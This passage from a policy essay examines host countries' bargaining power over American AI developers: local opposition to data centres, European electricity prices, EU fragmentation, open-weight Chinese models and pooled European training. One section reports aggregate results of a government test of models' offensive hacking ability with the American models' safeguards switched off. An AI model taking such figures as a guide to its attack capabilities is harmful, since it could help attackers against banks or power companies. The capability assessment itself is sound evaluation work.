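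A host has milder options than seizure, such as refusing to approve an expansion or charging the penalties in its contract. Either would hurt the developer without giving other investors reason to think their own property is at risk.

### Limits at home

Governments can also lose their bargaining power through domestic politics. Public opposition to data centres is growing in the United States. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey there in which opposition to local projects rose by 12 points in four months. This gives developers a reason to build abroad, but people elsewhere raise many of the same objections.

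Microsoft's planned €6.7 billion investment in the Spanish region of Aragón has caused political friction. The industry predicts that data centre expansion will create 80,000 jobs across Europe by 2030, while critics quoted by the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, expect far fewer and point out that much of the money goes abroad to pay for hardware. In the Dutch town of Zeewolde, a party opposed to a huge Meta data centre won the local elections in March 2022, and Meta abandoned the project that summer. A host can make such a reversal less likely by giving residents benefits they will notice, such as lower electricity bills, and by winning support from opposition parties before it signs a deal.

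Expensive electricity weakens European hosts' bargaining position. Woodward and Rogoyski put European industrial electricity prices at roughly twice American ones. In the Carnegie model, doubling the price of electricity costs a 100 MW site $441 million, so a European site would have to open about ten months earlier than an American one to offset that cost.

The EU also divides the powers it would need for a bargain. The Commission negotiates trade agreements, but national and local authorities approve buildings and grid connections, and national security remains the responsibility of each member state. A developer that dislikes one country's terms can go to a neighbouring country.

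Member states also disagree about what they want. According to ICLE, France favours strict limits on foreign cloud providers, while the Netherlands and the Nordic and Baltic countries reportedly prefer to manage the risks. RAND's *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* describes European strategies as fragmented and Europe's leverage as limited. Common minimum terms would help, but countries that can connect data centres quickly have the least reason to agree to them.

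### Using published models instead

A country that can manage without American models has less need to bargain for them. In July 2026, Moonshot released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and planned to publish its weights within two weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a joint British and American government assessment of the model's hacking ability, which is also useful for finding weaknesses before attackers do.

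| Test | Kimi K3 | Leading American models |
|---|---|---|
| Taking full control of a program, out of 41 tasks | 0 | 20 on average |
| Progress through a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Step 17 on average | Step 28.5 on average |
| Complete attacks, out of ten attempts | 1 | 6 or 7 |

The assessors switched off the American models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have got less help from them than these results suggest. Even so, a bank or power company that relied on Kimi K3 would miss weaknesses that an attacker with a better model could find. The gap in hacking skills matters much less for translation or office work. It may have grown since July, because American developers have released stronger models.

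Running Kimi K3 also takes expensive hardware. At one byte per parameter, a single copy would need two or three of Nvidia's eight-chip B200 systems, which cost about $600,000 each. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a state could run published models for its government and critical infrastructure for tens to low hundreds of millions of dollars. Most middle powers could afford that, but *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that data centres in most countries have no chips for advanced inference. Those countries would still need American export licences, or a share of the chips in a data centre they host.

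Either superpower could also make this option worse. In July there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese models with published weights, and Beijing could tell its companies to stop publishing them. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise states to keep their own copies of the weights, along with the machines to run them.

Buying Chinese hardware would be a much weaker alternative. Huawei makes too few chips to replace Nvidia's, and a host that bought from Huawei would risk losing access to American chips.

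### Training a European model together

Europe could also try to train its own frontier model. No European site has enough chips, but several data centres can train one model together if each uses part of the data and they regularly combine their results. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes how data centres near 23 power plants, linked by 4,800 km of fibre, could carry out a single 10 GW training run.

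*Pooling Europe's compute* (Andersson Lipcsey and Negele, 2026) finds that this approach would help Europe secure electricity, because utilities are more willing to supply several small sites than one enormous one. It would also help politically, because more countries would share the benefits. It would not produce more chips. Europe had about 123,000 H100-equivalents in operation at the beginning of 2026, compared with roughly 1.4 million in the United States. These totals are far below Stanford HAI's count for the world, so they probably cover only known clusters. By 2030, confirmed and likely projects would bring Europe to 3.2 million and the United States to at least 19.4 million.

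A rough calculation shows what that difference could mean. Better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. With a sixth of the American compute, Europe would reach the same level about

8 × log₂(19.4 ÷ 3.2) ≈ 21 months

later. This assumes equally good researchers and a single European project that uses every chip. On the other hand, no American developer would have all 19.4 million either. If the largest had a third of them, the delay would be about eight months.

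Other allies would add little compute at present. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025), which favours a joint project among middle powers, counted 79,000 H100-equivalents across the G7 countries other than the United States. Andersson Lipcsey and Negele think Europe is behind mainly because it lacks capital.

Despite decades of alliance with the United States, Europe paid for its own alternative to GPS, the Galileo satellites, partly because Washington could deny other countries access. But navigation satellites stay useful for many years, whereas a frontier model would need a better and more expensive successor almost immediately. A pooled European model is therefore more likely to become a good fallback than to remove the need for American ones.

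### When shared investment protects a host

Supporters of hosting argue that shared investment protects both sides, because a developer that has invested billions of dollars in a country will want to avoid a quarrel with it. Woodward and Rogoyski see a similar mutual dependence in American developers' growing foreign revenue. But that revenue did not stop the US government from issuing its order in June, and the immediate loss fell on Anthropic rather than the government.

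Shared investment is therefore better protection against a developer than against the US government. It works best when the chips are new and other data centres are full, because the developer then has the most to lose. It would restrain the US government only if the loss were large enough for American companies to lobby hard, or for the government itself to miss the capacity. Even then, officials who see a threat to national security may accept the loss.

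The US government can also restrict a host's users without disrupting the investment. Suppose it bars Portuguese users from a new model but lets the developer keep serving Americans from a data centre in Portugal. The developer loses its Portuguese sales of that model, but the data centre can earn as much as before. Portugal would have to use the contract to make the restriction expensive, for example with the electricity surcharge described earlier. Without such a clause, it could only protest or shut down a data centre whose operator was still paying its bills.
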